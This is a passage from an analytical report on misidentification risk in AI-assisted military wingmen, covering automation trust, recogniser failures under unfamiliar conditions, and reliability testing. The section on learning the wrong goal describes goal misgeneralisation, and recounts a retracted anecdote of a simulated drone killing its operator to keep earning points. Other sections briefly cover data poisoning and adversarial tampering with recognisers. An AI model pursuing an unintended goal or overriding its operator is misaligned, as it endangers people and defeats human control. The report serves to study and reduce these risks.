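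*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports an experiment in which 131 students received advice from a program that was right 75 percent of the time. The students made better and faster decisions, and reported less workload, when they could see how the program had reached its advice. Some also saw whether its confidence was given as "somewhat" or "highly" confident. On the "somewhat" trials they rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice, so the confidence information brought no overall benefit.

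This only partly agrees with the Canadian finding that disclosure helps. In both experiments people used what they learned about the aid's reliability, but in the Australian one it made them more suspicious in general rather than helping them pick out the errors. Whether that would be good in combat depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. Fighters defending a wide area might accept losing some correct shots to avoid a wrong one, while a carrier's defenders might not.

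Tatasciore and colleagues note that in two of their group's earlier studies, fuller explanations had helped people accept good advice more than they had helped them reject bad advice. Another team found that explanations made people worse at rejecting bad advice. To prevent friendly fire, a pilot has to refuse a shot that the software wrongly proposes. An explanation that makes proposals more persuasive could lead pilots to accept more of these wrong proposals, even if it improves their overall accuracy.

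In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) let students decide on each mission whether to see the fuller explanation from a program that was right 80 percent of the time. The students asked for it on 41 percent of missions, and more often when a mission seemed hard, but not more often when a mistake would cost them more money. So an air force should not assume that pilots will call up the evidence whenever the stakes are high. Having the choice did not improve the students' decisions, even though people might study an explanation more carefully if they had asked for it. The fixed explanations didn't improve accuracy in this study either, but they did when the researchers pooled all their studies that used the task.

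Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues found in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* that people decided more slowly and less accurately without a recommendation, although they appeared to scrutinise the evidence more. The extra information improved their decisions only when a recommendation came with it.

Designers are already developing cockpit displays for this job, before the evidence is available. In *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams*, Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich (2026) present a display from the German Aerospace Center that lets a fighter pilot compare plans for several drones. An icon turns yellow or red when a plan endangers friendly aircraft, which is useful only if the system has correctly identified those aircraft as friendly. Fighter pilots helped develop the display, but tests with them were still being planned when the paper appeared.

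### From the laboratory to the cockpit

These experiments support human approval as a partial safeguard. If a pilot caught 70 percent of the software's wrong labels, as the estimate for the cadets implies, requiring the pilot's approval would cut friendly fire from that cause by more than two-thirds. But the cadets had the advantage of seeing a picture of the aircraft and giving their own answer before they heard the AI's. A pilot directing a wingman beyond visual range may have no picture, and may first see the target already labeled "hostile".

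The experiments probably differ most from combat in how often the aid is wrong. A student who works through 150 missions with an 80 percent reliable adviser meets 30 mistakes in one session, and learns of each one straight afterwards. If one in every 1,000 of a wingman's hostile labels were wrong, a pilot who approved five targets per sortie would meet a wrong label about once in 200 sorties. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people accept more wrong advice from an aid that is consistently accurate than from one whose accuracy varies. If that holds in the air, pilots will catch a smaller share of the errors as the software improves. There may still be less friendly fire, since the software would make fewer errors.

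The laboratory experiments also lack danger. Students who reject good advice lose only part of a small bonus, but a pilot may be killed. Danger could make pilots check more carefully or fire sooner, and the reservists' experiment gives only slight evidence that they would fire sooner. Most of the Canadian work also concerned infantry, who must judge people at close range, and the Australian students were not shooting at anything.

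In the shootdowns, trained crews showed the same kind of misplaced trust. The Gettysburg's crew trusted a display without friendly symbols, much as participants with the delayed map fired where it showed nobody. The participants had less excuse, because they were warned in half of the tests with a delay, while nobody had warned the people on watch that night.

The laboratory results fit the Patriot crews less well, because the Army had taught those crews to trust the system. Participants who have just seen an aid fail several times are in much the same position as the officers who held fire at 15 false missiles the day after the F/A-18 shootdown. None of these experiments reproduced the situation of the crews who fired, who had rarely or never known the system to be wrong and had only seconds to decide whether it was wrong now.

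## Experiments on machine recognition under unfamiliar conditions and tampering

When a wingman's software mislabels fewer aircraft, the team relies less on pilots to catch its mistakes. Software can mislabel an aircraft for three reasons, and each needs its own remedy.

Ordinary recognition errors occur in familiar conditions, and testers can measure how often they happen before anyone relies on the recogniser. Misgeneralisation is a learned system's wrong behaviour in conditions unlike its training, such as a new viewing angle or an aircraft type missing from the training data. The measured error rate no longer applies in those conditions. In compromised targeting, an adversary corrupts the choice of target by tampering with data, software, sensors or communications, so the errors may occur when they do the most harm.

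The Patriot software of 2003 used criteria that engineers had written, so the British board could examine them and call them too broad. A learned recogniser derives its criteria from examples, and its developers may not know what those criteria are until conditions change.

### How a recogniser produces a label and a score

Most current recognisers are neural networks, programs with up to billions of adjustable numbers. During training, developers feed in images with known labels, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers until the outputs mostly match the labels. The trained network condenses each new image into a shorter list of numbers, called features, which tend to be similar for similar objects. It then uses the features to calculate a score for each type of object it was trained to recognise.

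A final step, called softmax, turns the scores into percentages that add up to 100. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. The type with the highest percentage becomes the label, and developers often treat that percentage as the software's confidence.

Suppose a recogniser distinguishes three types of aircraft and gives them scores of 4, 1 and 1. Softmax turns these into 91 percent for the first type and 4.5 percent for each of the others. Scores of −6, −9 and −9 produce the same percentages, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. An aircraft that matches all three types badly can therefore still get 91 percent for one of them, if it matches that type a little less badly than the others.

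The percentages also include no option for an object of unknown type. Safaei and VS (2022) pointed out in *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* that existing target recognisers were built on the assumption that every object would belong to a type from their training. The alternative is open-set recognition, which *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes as classifying known objects accurately and rejecting unknown ones.

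A network's confidence is useful if it is calibrated. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) explains that about 60 percent of the labels given with 60 percent confidence should then be correct. A network that is calibrated in familiar conditions may not be in unfamiliar ones. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), a network trained to read digits from two collections of images had an average gap between confidence and accuracy of about 1.5 percentage points on those collections and about 16 points on a third.

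### Results from military systems

The clearest military example is an experimental US Air Force recogniser, described in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. It first received data from a sensor that searched for one surface-to-surface missile at a slanted angle, then from another that searched for several missiles from almost directly above. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, said in December 2021 that the recogniser had been right perhaps 25 percent of the time but was "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

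A pilot who saw only the confidence score would have been badly misled. Simpson blamed the training data, but the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test can't show which change was responsible.

Bloomberg figures quoted by The Kyiv Independent show that soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding targets in imagery with AI. Maven's rate fell to 30 percent in snow. The software may well have improved since then. In 2026 the Pentagon made Maven an official programme of record and pushed for its adoption across the services, Air Force Times reported. The same article quotes a Ukrainian weapons maker who considers autonomous targeting effective in large offensives "where targets are not camouflaged".

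Both military examples concern objects on the ground, and neither came with data that outsiders could check. Controlled comparisons rely on public datasets used as substitutes, mostly radar images of vehicles and ships.

### What happens when one condition changes

Synthetic aperture radar combines echoes collected along an aircraft's or satellite's path into a detailed picture of the surface below. For decades researchers have tested recognisers on MSTAR, a 1990s set of such pictures showing ten types of military vehicle, and the best now score about 99 percent. In *ATRNet-STAR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced a harder set with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. They trained ten recognisers and changed one condition at a time between training and testing. Random guessing would be right 2.5 percent of the time.

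| Change between training and testing | Training images | Accuracy of the best recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68,091 | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency band | 27,711 | 89.2% |
| Polarisation (the orientation of the radio waves) | 24,361 | 84.6% |
| Steeper view, from 15 degrees below horizontal to 30, 45 and 60 | 24,361 | 43.1% |
| Scene, from open ground to city, factory and woodland | 19,584 | 33.6% |
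| Side of the vehicle facing the radar | 18,636 | 29.0% |

The training sets also differ in size, which could explain part of the decline but not most of it. The best accuracy was about twice as high for the change of polarisation as for the steeper view, even though the recognisers had the same number of training images for both. No recogniser did best in every row, and Liu and colleagues found no good way of handling the changes of scene and angle.

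Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, studied viewing angle more closely with the same images and a fixed amount of training data. Average accuracy was 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help, but Shaya did not test whether adding images at every angle would help. When an aircraft turns, the viewing angle can change by tens of degrees within seconds.

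A change of sensor can make a recogniser much worse at telling classes apart with little effect on its overall accuracy. In *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026) trained networks on one satellite's pictures of cargo ships, tankers and fishing vessels, and tested them on sharper pictures from another. One network was right 64.5 percent of the time because it recognised almost every cargo ship, and cargo ships made up 64.5 percent of the test set. It recognised no tankers or fishing vessels. Overall accuracy would be even more misleading for combat identification. With 4,000 friends for every enemy, software that labelled everything friendly would be right 99.98 percent of the time.

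Detectors that find vehicles in aerial photographs also perform worse in new locations. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) used generative AI to create labelled training images for new places. Detectors trained with these images scored 4 to 23 percent higher on a standard measure of detection than detectors trained only on the original location. Developers can therefore recover some of the loss if they know where the system will be used and can get some images from there. An air force may lack comparable knowledge and images of an enemy's newest aircraft.

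### Recognising the background

Shaya blanked out the vehicles to find out what the networks were relying on. On MSTAR, a network given only a thin frame of ground around the edge of each picture still identified the right vehicle 73 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. On the newer set, accuracy was 63 percent with the vehicle removed. The networks were using differences in the ground that happened to match particular vehicles in those collections.

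On new scenes these clues became misleading. A network that scored 96.8 percent on its training scenes scored 22.8 percent on unfamiliar ones, and 30.8 percent when Shaya blanked out the background instead of the vehicle. The improvement confirms that the background was doing harm, but it recovers only 8 of the 74 points lost, so most of the decline must have other causes. (The square left visible was larger than most of the vehicles, so some misleading ground remained.)

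SARATR-X, a network first trained on about 180,000 radar images, relied on the background more than a network first trained on ordinary photographs. The two were about equally accurate on complete images, so a standard test would not have revealed the difference. Reliance on the background may matter less in air combat, because sky is usually plainer than ground. But a network could learn other shortcuts, for instance if most of the images of enemy aircraft in its training data came from one sensor.

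### When the library lacks a type

The experiment most relevant to new wingmen concerns gaps in the training data. Shaya trained networks on all 40 types of vehicle at one angle but only 30 of them at a second angle, then tested the networks at the second angle. When the angles were 45 degrees apart, the networks correctly named the ten types left out at that second angle only 9 percent of the time. Their accuracy was higher, at 22 percent, when none of the types had training images at the second angle.

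The networks misidentified 89.5 percent of the pictures of missing types as one of the other 30 types, compared with the 75 percent expected from random guessing. Shaya suggests that they had learned to treat the angle as a sign that the vehicle was one of those 30. They recognised the 30 types fairly well, so a user would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

Shaya calls such mistakes "confident", but the experiment recorded only labels, not confidence scores, and the networks had no option to answer "unknown". Even so, the experiment suggests that if a friendly wingman entered service after a recogniser was trained, the recogniser might label it as an enemy drone if that was the closest match in its library. As a simple safeguard, Shaya proposes that the software could refer an image to a person whenever a candidate type has no training image near the viewing angle, which is usually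 known. In the air, however, the software would first have to estimate which way the other aircraft was pointing.

*What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) trained drone detectors on one collection of infrared images and tested them on others. On the worst pairing of training and test collections, the detectors scored below 0.095 on a scale where 1 is perfect, though they scored much higher on other pairings. Even on familiar collections, they consistently mistook aircraft for drones, which could endanger crews if defenders fire more readily at drones.

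### Recognising aircraft

There is less public evidence on aircraft. The very short radar pulses described by the Office of Technology Assessment in 1993 produce a high-resolution range profile, a graph of how strongly each part of an object reflects along the line of sight. One widely used set of measured profiles covers only three aeroplanes, a Yak-42 airliner, a Cessna Citation business jet and a propeller-driven An-26, according to *Variational Temporal Deep Generative Model for Radar HRRP Target Recognition* (2020). The training data are usually chosen to cover almost every angle from which the aircraft appear in the test data, so tests on this set don't measure how well a system would recognise a fighter from an unfamiliar angle.

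*High-Resolution Range Profile Classifiers Require Aspect-Angle Awareness* (2026) found that classifiers given an estimate of the viewing angle did better on all three of its datasets, which contained ships and ground vehicles. *Intelligent Known and Novel Aircraft Recognition* (2024) describes software designed for combat identification. It measures how similar a military aircraft in a satellite picture is to a few examples, rather than choosing from a fixed list, so users can add new types without starting again. Larger networks were better at this comparison. Satellite pictures show aircraft from above, a view a wingman would rarely have in a fight.

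### Can software notice that something is unfamiliar?

A recogniser that could detect when a picture was unlike its training data could label the object "unknown" and leave the decision to a person. US Navy and Air Force researchers tested one way of doing this with public images (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025, *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*). They trained networks on simulated radar pictures of ten military vehicles with heavy random noise added. A detector compared the features of each new picture with those of the nearest training example. It flagged the picture as unfamiliar if the difference was greater than for 99 percent of the training pictures.

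The researchers examined four of the networks in detail, and the ranges below cover all four.

| Pictures tested | Flagged as unfamiliar | Correctly labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated vehicles without the added noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real vehicles at a familiar angle | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real vehicles seen from more steeply above | 82–96% | 26–81% |
| Photographs of small objects | 100% | Not applicable |

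The detector flagged everything that was obviously out of place, but it was much less useful for vehicles. It flagged many simulated pictures that the networks labelled correctly, and fewer of the real pictures, which the networks mislabelled more often. Rainey and colleagues' counts imply that it failed to flag between 44 and 77 percent of the real vehicles that the networks mislabelled at a familiar angle. Its flags did carry some information, since the networks were wrong more often about flagged pictures of real vehicles at that angle than about unflagged ones. The researchers concluded that unfamiliarity was a poor substitute for measuring accuracy.

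Awais and colleagues removed one type of ship from the training data and tested whether the networks were less confident about ships of that type than about known ones. On their scale, 50 percent is no better than chance and 100 percent is perfect. Confidence scored between 42 and 75 percent across six combinations of ship type and dataset, even though the researchers reported only the best of six networks for each combination. In three of the combinations, the networks tended to be more confident about the unknown ships. Measuring how far a ship's features lay from the training examples worked better in most cases. It scored up to 88 percent, but only 48 percent in the hardest case.

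The distance measure was also poor at detecting ordinary mistakes in identifying known ships. A wingman would therefore need separate warnings for new types and for familiar types that it may have mislabelled.

Some earlier results were more encouraging. *An Entropy-Awareness Meta-Learning Method for SAR Open-Set ATR* (2023) reported precise rejection of unknown vehicles on MSTAR, even when the angle changed. But Shaya's experiment shows that much of the information in MSTAR lies in the ground around the vehicles, so success on MSTAR may not carry over to new places. *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (2024) also warns that a detector with a fixed threshold becomes less accurate as the number of new types grows.

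Software could instead adapt to new conditions during use. Li (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, tested several methods of doing this on ordinary photographs and found that they struggled to recognise known objects while rejecting unknown ones. Some unknown objects also got into the data the methods were learning from. A wingman that adapted in this way could misidentify a new aircraft and then learn from that mistake as if it were correct. Its software would also have changed since it was tested on the ground.

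### When software learns the wrong goal

Unlike a recogniser, which only assigns labels, mission autonomy software also chooses actions. If it learns to do so by trial and error, it can fail in new conditions by competently pursuing something its designers did not intend. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls this goal misgeneralisation and distinguishes it from capability misgeneralisation, in which the system becomes incompetent.

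*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the best-known example, which uses a video game. Software controlled a character that earned a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right of the level during training. The software learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin, the character still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the right-hand end. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward throughout training, so training had not taught the software which one its designers meant.

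The same ambiguity could arise in target selection. If every aircraft ahead of a simulated wingman in training is an enemy, attacking enemies and attacking whatever is ahead would earn the same reward. A missile test with a single enemy target, like those the wingman programmes have reported, could not show which behaviour the software had learned. To find out, testers would have to put friendly aircraft where enemies had always been in training.

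The extent of this danger depends on how much of the software learned by trial and error and how much engineers wrote as fixed rules. Requiring an operator to order each attack also limits the harm a mistaken goal can cause, although the software may still decide which targets to propose. There is no public evidence of goal misgeneralisation in a military wingman.

More varied training reduced the problem in the game experiments. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tested a method that concentrates training on situations where the software falls furthest short of the best possible result. In simple grid worlds, this method was more robust than random variation, although it did not always find the ideal behaviour. Making the software more capable may not help, because it could pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

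### The drone that attacked its operator

A widely repeated story about a military drone is not evidence of any of this. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying air defence missiles. According to the Irish Times (2023), he said that when the operator forbade an attack, the drone "killed the operator". PolitiFact relates the next part of the story, in which the drone had learned not to kill the operator and destroyed the communication tower instead.

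No such simulation took place. On 2 June the Royal Aeronautical Society, which had hosted the conference, published a correction in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and called the story a thought experiment from outside the military. He said "We've never run that experiment", according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*.

The story illustrates a different problem from the coin game. The imaginary drone did what its designers had rewarded, destroying missiles, but they had forgotten to penalise harm to the operator. In the game the reward was right, but the software learned to do something else that also happened to earn it.

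### Tampering and the published defences

All the failures measured so far happened without an enemy trying to cause them. An enemy could interfere with the examples a recogniser learns from, the signals its sensors receive, the computer that runs it or the messages it exchanges with other aircraft. Much less is public about how badly such interference would affect military systems.

*Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) presents a method for learning from radar images when some of the training labels are wrong, and tests it on MSTAR. The method could help defend against an enemy who tampers with the labels, and could also help when people mislabel images by accident. Random mistakes are probably easier to cope with than ones an enemy has chosen.

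*Robust HRRP Recognition under Interrupted Sampling Repeater Jamming* (2025) tests a recogniser against deliberate interference with the radar signal. The experiment used simulated profiles of six military aircraft, including the F-16 and F-22, and measured profiles of five civil types. It tested the recogniser on forms of interference from its training and on six unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar forms are the fairer test, since an enemy may use interference the defender has not prepared for. Because the military profiles were simulated, the experiment cannot establish how the recogniser would perform against real military aircraft.

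DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, began the Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme because existing defences protected only against specific attacks known in advance. DARPA's (2019) announcement gave the example of an altered stop sign that a recogniser classified as a 45 mph speed limit sign, though a person would have recognised it easily. The programme's public products, described by DARPA (2021), include a test bed called Armory and a software toolbox that researchers can use to compare defences under the same conditions.

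By 2024 GARD was due to wind down. Turek, a DARPA official, told DefenseScoop (2024) that the programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and had given some of its tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. Turek gave no error rates, so the statement does not show how well the defences would work on a combat aircraft.

DARPA has since acknowledged that most demonstrations of attacks on AI took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the system, so the results may not reflect real operations. The danger could be smaller than the results suggest, or the tests may have missed weaknesses that appear only in a complete system. When DARPA gave notice of its next programme, it said there was no known reported group of people and tools that assessed deployed military AI for such weaknesses, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military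 researchers eye project to assess vulnerabilities of artificial intelligence*.

That programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is meant to create such a group. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), it covers systems that recognise objects or control vehicles, but not language models. It also covers tampering with the computer environment in which a model runs, which matters because even a well-trained recogniser offers no protection if someone can alter its output.

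The plan described by AFCEA, a defence communications association, starts with four months of preparation, followed by nine months of exercises that include uncrewed ground vehicles. BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported in February. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that covers ground and air systems and includes field tests. As of December 2026, DARPA does not appear to have published any results from SABER.

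### How a wrong label spreads through a team

If one wingman mislabels a friend and does not send the label to other aircraft, the error involves only that wingman's operator and weapons. Other aircraft may have a better view, and a conflicting label from one of them could warn the operator. This is the easiest error to contain, provided that someone compares the labels before the wingman fires.

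Once an aircraft adds an identity label to the shared air picture, other aircraft may pass it on, and the first aircraft may mistake its own label for independent confirmation. To prevent this, each label would need to include a record of which aircraft assigned it and on what evidence, so that the team counted it only once. Corrections would have to reach every aircraft that received a mistaken label, including those that were out of contact when somebody noticed the mistake.

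A strike in 2026 shows how faulty shared data can lead to an attack without any tampering. US forces had used AI to help select thousands of targets but missed a note that one of them was a school, according to The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times. The article describes ageing target databases, and US investigators thought American forces had probably hit the school. This was a fixed target on the ground, not friendly fire, but the people who relied on the database were in much the same position as a pilot who receives a label over a datalink.

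Every copy of the software may make the same mistake. If a new friendly aircraft is missing from the training data, none of the wingmen can recognise it, so checking with a second one adds little. Tampering can have the same effect if it reaches the training data or a software update that all the aircraft install. Interference with a sensor is more likely to affect only the aircraft within range.

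Two wingmen with the same recogniser might still disagree about an aircraft they saw from different directions. One of Shaya's networks, trained at 30 degrees, was right 71 percent of the time at 45 degrees but only 30 percent at 60. The team could treat such a disagreement as a reason to hold fire, though neither Shaya nor Rainey and colleagues tested this. It would work best for unfamiliar angles, and less well for a type missing from the training data, which both wingmen might mistake for the same enemy.

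A valid IFF reply offers better protection because it does not depend on what the recogniser learned. The team could forbid attacks on any aircraft that had given a valid reply, and a separate runtime monitor could enforce the rule. The safety of a friend with a broken transponder would still depend on the recogniser and on whoever questioned the label it gave.

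## How far testing can limit the risk

Testers can put friendly aircraft in front of an uncrewed wingman, count how many its software labels hostile or tries to attack, and divide by the number of friends. Accident investigators can't calculate this rate because they don't know how many friends went unharmed. The lowest rate testers can establish depends mostly on how many trials they run.

### What an error-free record proves

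If the software has a probability p of wrongly engaging a friend in each independent trial, the chance of no wrong engagements in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent. For large n, this limit is close to 3/n, so 300 error-free trials support a limit of 1 percent, and 30,000 support a limit of 1 in 10,000.

Even if testing shows that a system mislabels no more than 1 in 10,000 friends as hostile, about 29 percent of its hostile labels could be wrong when there are 4,000 friends for every enemy. Reducing that share to 1 percent would require a rate of 1 in 400,000, which would take about 1.2 million error-free trials to establish.

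The same calculation applies to a whole campaign. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties over Iraq in 2003. Keeping the expected number of wrong engagements below one in a campaign of that size requires a rate below 1 in 41,000 sorties. Testers would need about 123,000 error-free trials to support a claim that the rate is that low, three times as many as the sorties the coalition flew. If one trial ended in a wrong engagement, they would need about 195,000 trials in total.

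In classical statistics, the "95 percent" means that if the true rate were above the limit, the chance of an error-free test would be at most 5 percent, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. It does not mean that the rate has a 95 percent chance of being below the limit. To calculate that chance, testers also need to say how likely they thought various rates were before the test.

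### When the limit is too optimistic

The formula assumes independent trials. Suppose testers fly 100 missions, and on each one the software assesses 300 friendly aircraft from much the same angle in the same weather, giving 30,000 results in all. If the software either works in a day's conditions or doesn't, the testers have learned about as much as they would from 100 independent trials, and the limit is about 3 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000.

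Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, studied how an assessor's confidence in software changes if the assessor suspects that failures come in clusters. The two unknowns in their model are the chance that the software fails on any given run and the chance that it fails again straight after a failure. They found that assuming that test runs are independent sometimes does no harm, but that in other cases a perfect record justified less confidence than a record with some failures. One possible explanation is that a few isolated failures suggest that failures don't cluster, whereas a perfect record could also come from software that rarely starts to fail but then fails repeatedly.

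Trials also have to resemble combat conditions. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that a reliability figure for software applies only to a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to convert it for another. For example, the radar recognisers lost more than half their accuracy when the view became steeper. A thousand more trials at the old angle would have given a more precise error rate for that angle, but not an error rate for the steeper one.

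Testing is even less reliable when an enemy deliberately changes the environment. If the software fails in only one situation in 100,000, but the enemy can bring that situation about, the average failure rate is a poor guide to how often the software will fail in combat. Repeating the same trials cannot remove this problem.

Software updates also weaken the limit that testing can put on the risk. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that tests support a reliability claim only if they used the same version of the software that the claim covers. Littlewood and Strigini noted that a bad fix may introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much less reliable it could make a program. The only way they saw to gain confidence in a fix was to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure.

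### The case that testing cannot be enough

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli argued that no practical amount of testing could establish the reliability that airliners need. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which has a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers should expect to wait 114 years for a single failure.

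Extrapolating from how quickly a program improves as engineers repair it does not avoid the need for very long testing. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98 percent after the first repair to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the airliner standard after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Testing finds the big faults early, and the remaining ones are rare and slow to find. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same pattern in a command and control system, where nearly 12 times as much testing made the software less than four times as reliable.

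Wingmen do not need to meet the airliner standard. If a sortie lasts four hours, one wrong engagement in 41,000 sorties is about 6 per million hours. Butler and Finelli call this range "moderate reliability", and their argument that tests would take impossibly long applies to rates below one per 10 million hours. Littlewood and Strigini also note that military systems often have looser safety requirements than civil ones, since the simple, conservative designs that are safest against faults may protect people less well from the enemy. Flying 123,000 trials would therefore be very expensive but not absurd.

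Even that many trials leave a good deal of doubt. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that, for an observer with no other information, a system that has run for a period t₀ without failure has a t₀ / (t₀ + t) chance of running for a further period t without failure. It therefore has an even chance of running as long again. After 123,000 error-free sorties, the chance of completing a campaign of 41,000 without a wrong engagement would be 75 percent. A 95 percent chance would require about 779,000 error-free sorties.

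Both papers also reject the shortcut of having different teams write separate versions and assuming that the versions will fail independently. Experiments had shown that separate versions improve reliability, but by much less than they would if their failures were independent. One reason is that some inputs are hard for everybody. A friendly fighter seen head-on with a dead transponder may well be hard for every company's mission autonomy software to identify.

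### How prior evidence can reduce the number of trials

By the time software is assessed, engineers have inspected its design, tested its parts and perhaps proved that some of them are correct. Zhao and colleagues developed a method for including this evidence without exaggerating it. The assessor makes one limited statement, such as being 90 percent confident that the software meets a demanding target. The method then uses the least favourable set of beliefs that fits the statement.

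Under classical statistics, a self-driving car must drive 275 million miles without a death before an assessor can claim with 95 percent confidence that it kills no more people per mile than human drivers do. An assessor who begins 90 percent confident that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million. One who begins only 10 percent confident of this needs 476 million, so weak prior evidence raises the requirement above the classical figure.

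Under the same formula, the confident assessor needs about 31,000 error-free sorties to meet the 1-in-41,000 target and the doubtful one needs about 213,000, compared with 123,000 under the classical method. The confident assessor must be 90 percent sure before the first sortie that the true rate is below 1 in 4.1 million.

Such confidence has no obvious source. One possible source is the developer's record with similar products, for which Littlewood and Strigini also give a formula. If all of the last n products met their targets, an observer with no other information should estimate the probability that the next one will meet its target as (n + 1) / (n + 2). A developer would need eight successes out of eight to reach 90 percent. No company has put eight uncrewed wingmen into service, and programmes for other aircraft would count only if they were similar in the ways that matter.

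A software update brings back much of the doubt that testing had removed. Suppose the developer releases an update after the confident assessor has completed 31,000 sorties. By Zhao and colleagues' formula for this case, an assessor who is 99 percent sure the update is no worse needs about 8,500 more sorties. An assessor who is only 80 percent sure needs about 79,000, more than the original version needed. The earlier sorties tested the old version, so they count as evidence about the new one only to the extent that the assessor trusts the comparison.

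The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Littlewood and Strigini had already written that very strong claims require very strong prior beliefs, and in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) they denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can establish. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence about it. Ashmore, writing at Britain's defence laboratory, similarly argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that putting a number on software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case. Standards therefore tend not to require a number, so a developer who only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce the risk.

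### From simulation to service

A computer can run 123,000 simulated encounters quickly, so the number of trials need not be an obstacle. Makers of self-driving cars already test in simulation. By 2020 Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles and driven about 20 million real ones. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that fast computers had shifted the doubt to whether the test set-up is realistic and whether the program that marks each answer right or wrong is correct.

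Simulation is best at limiting the errors that software makes when its inputs behave as the designers expect. It cannot expose a fault that nobody has modelled. If electromagnetic interference caused the false missile tracks that Patriot crews saw in 2003, a simulator would not have reproduced them unless someone had thought to include the interference.

Hardware tests connect real transponders, radios and computers to simulated aircraft. They can expose equipment that does not work together, such as the inconsistent Link 16 messages that kept Mode 5 identities off some screens in 2013. They can also cheaply repeat a particular fault. Testers could cut the power to a transponder 300 times in different ways and count how often the cockpit warning failed to appear. Such a test would probably have revealed the gap in the Tornado's warning system. But these tests cannot show how a tired crew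 will respond to the warning.

Only live flights with mixed traffic combine real sensors, radio interference, pilots, controllers and allied equipment. The Pentagon's Joint Staff runs a recurring exercise for this purpose, Bold Quest, which grew out of earlier work on combat identification. Allied countries and the US services bring their own equipment and test it together. Participants can simulate the weapon release, so a mistake harms no one and the organisers can record it.

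But live flights are few. US and allied aircraft flew 272 sorties in the Mode 5 test of June 2013. Even if none of those sorties had included a wrong identification, and each had counted as an independent trial, the upper limit on the error rate would have been about 1.1 percent. The published results describe which systems worked together rather than giving an error rate. This was useful because a fault that affects every Patriot or Aegis interrogator will show up in a handful of sorties, but the test was too small to rule out rare faults.

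In adversarial testing, an authorised team tries to make the system fail. A single success proves that a weakness exists, even if random trials would have taken years to find it. It does not show how often the weakness would matter in war, because the team chose the conditions. If the team finds nothing, the 3/n limit on the failure rate still does not apply, because the team's attempts are not random samples and an enemy may have more time or better ideas. DARPA's SABER programme is meant to build such a team for military AI.

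Operators can keep measuring identification errors after an aircraft enters service. During training, the software could label every aircraft it meets while its own aircraft's weapons stay disabled, and analysts could compare the labels with flight records. If 500 wingmen each flew four sorties a month and met five friendly aircraft on each, they would have 10,000 encounters a month, or 120,000 a year. Many would be nearly identical, and peacetime flying includes little jamming or battle damage. But no other method could collect so many real encounters, and this one would also record the near misses that accident investigations leave out.

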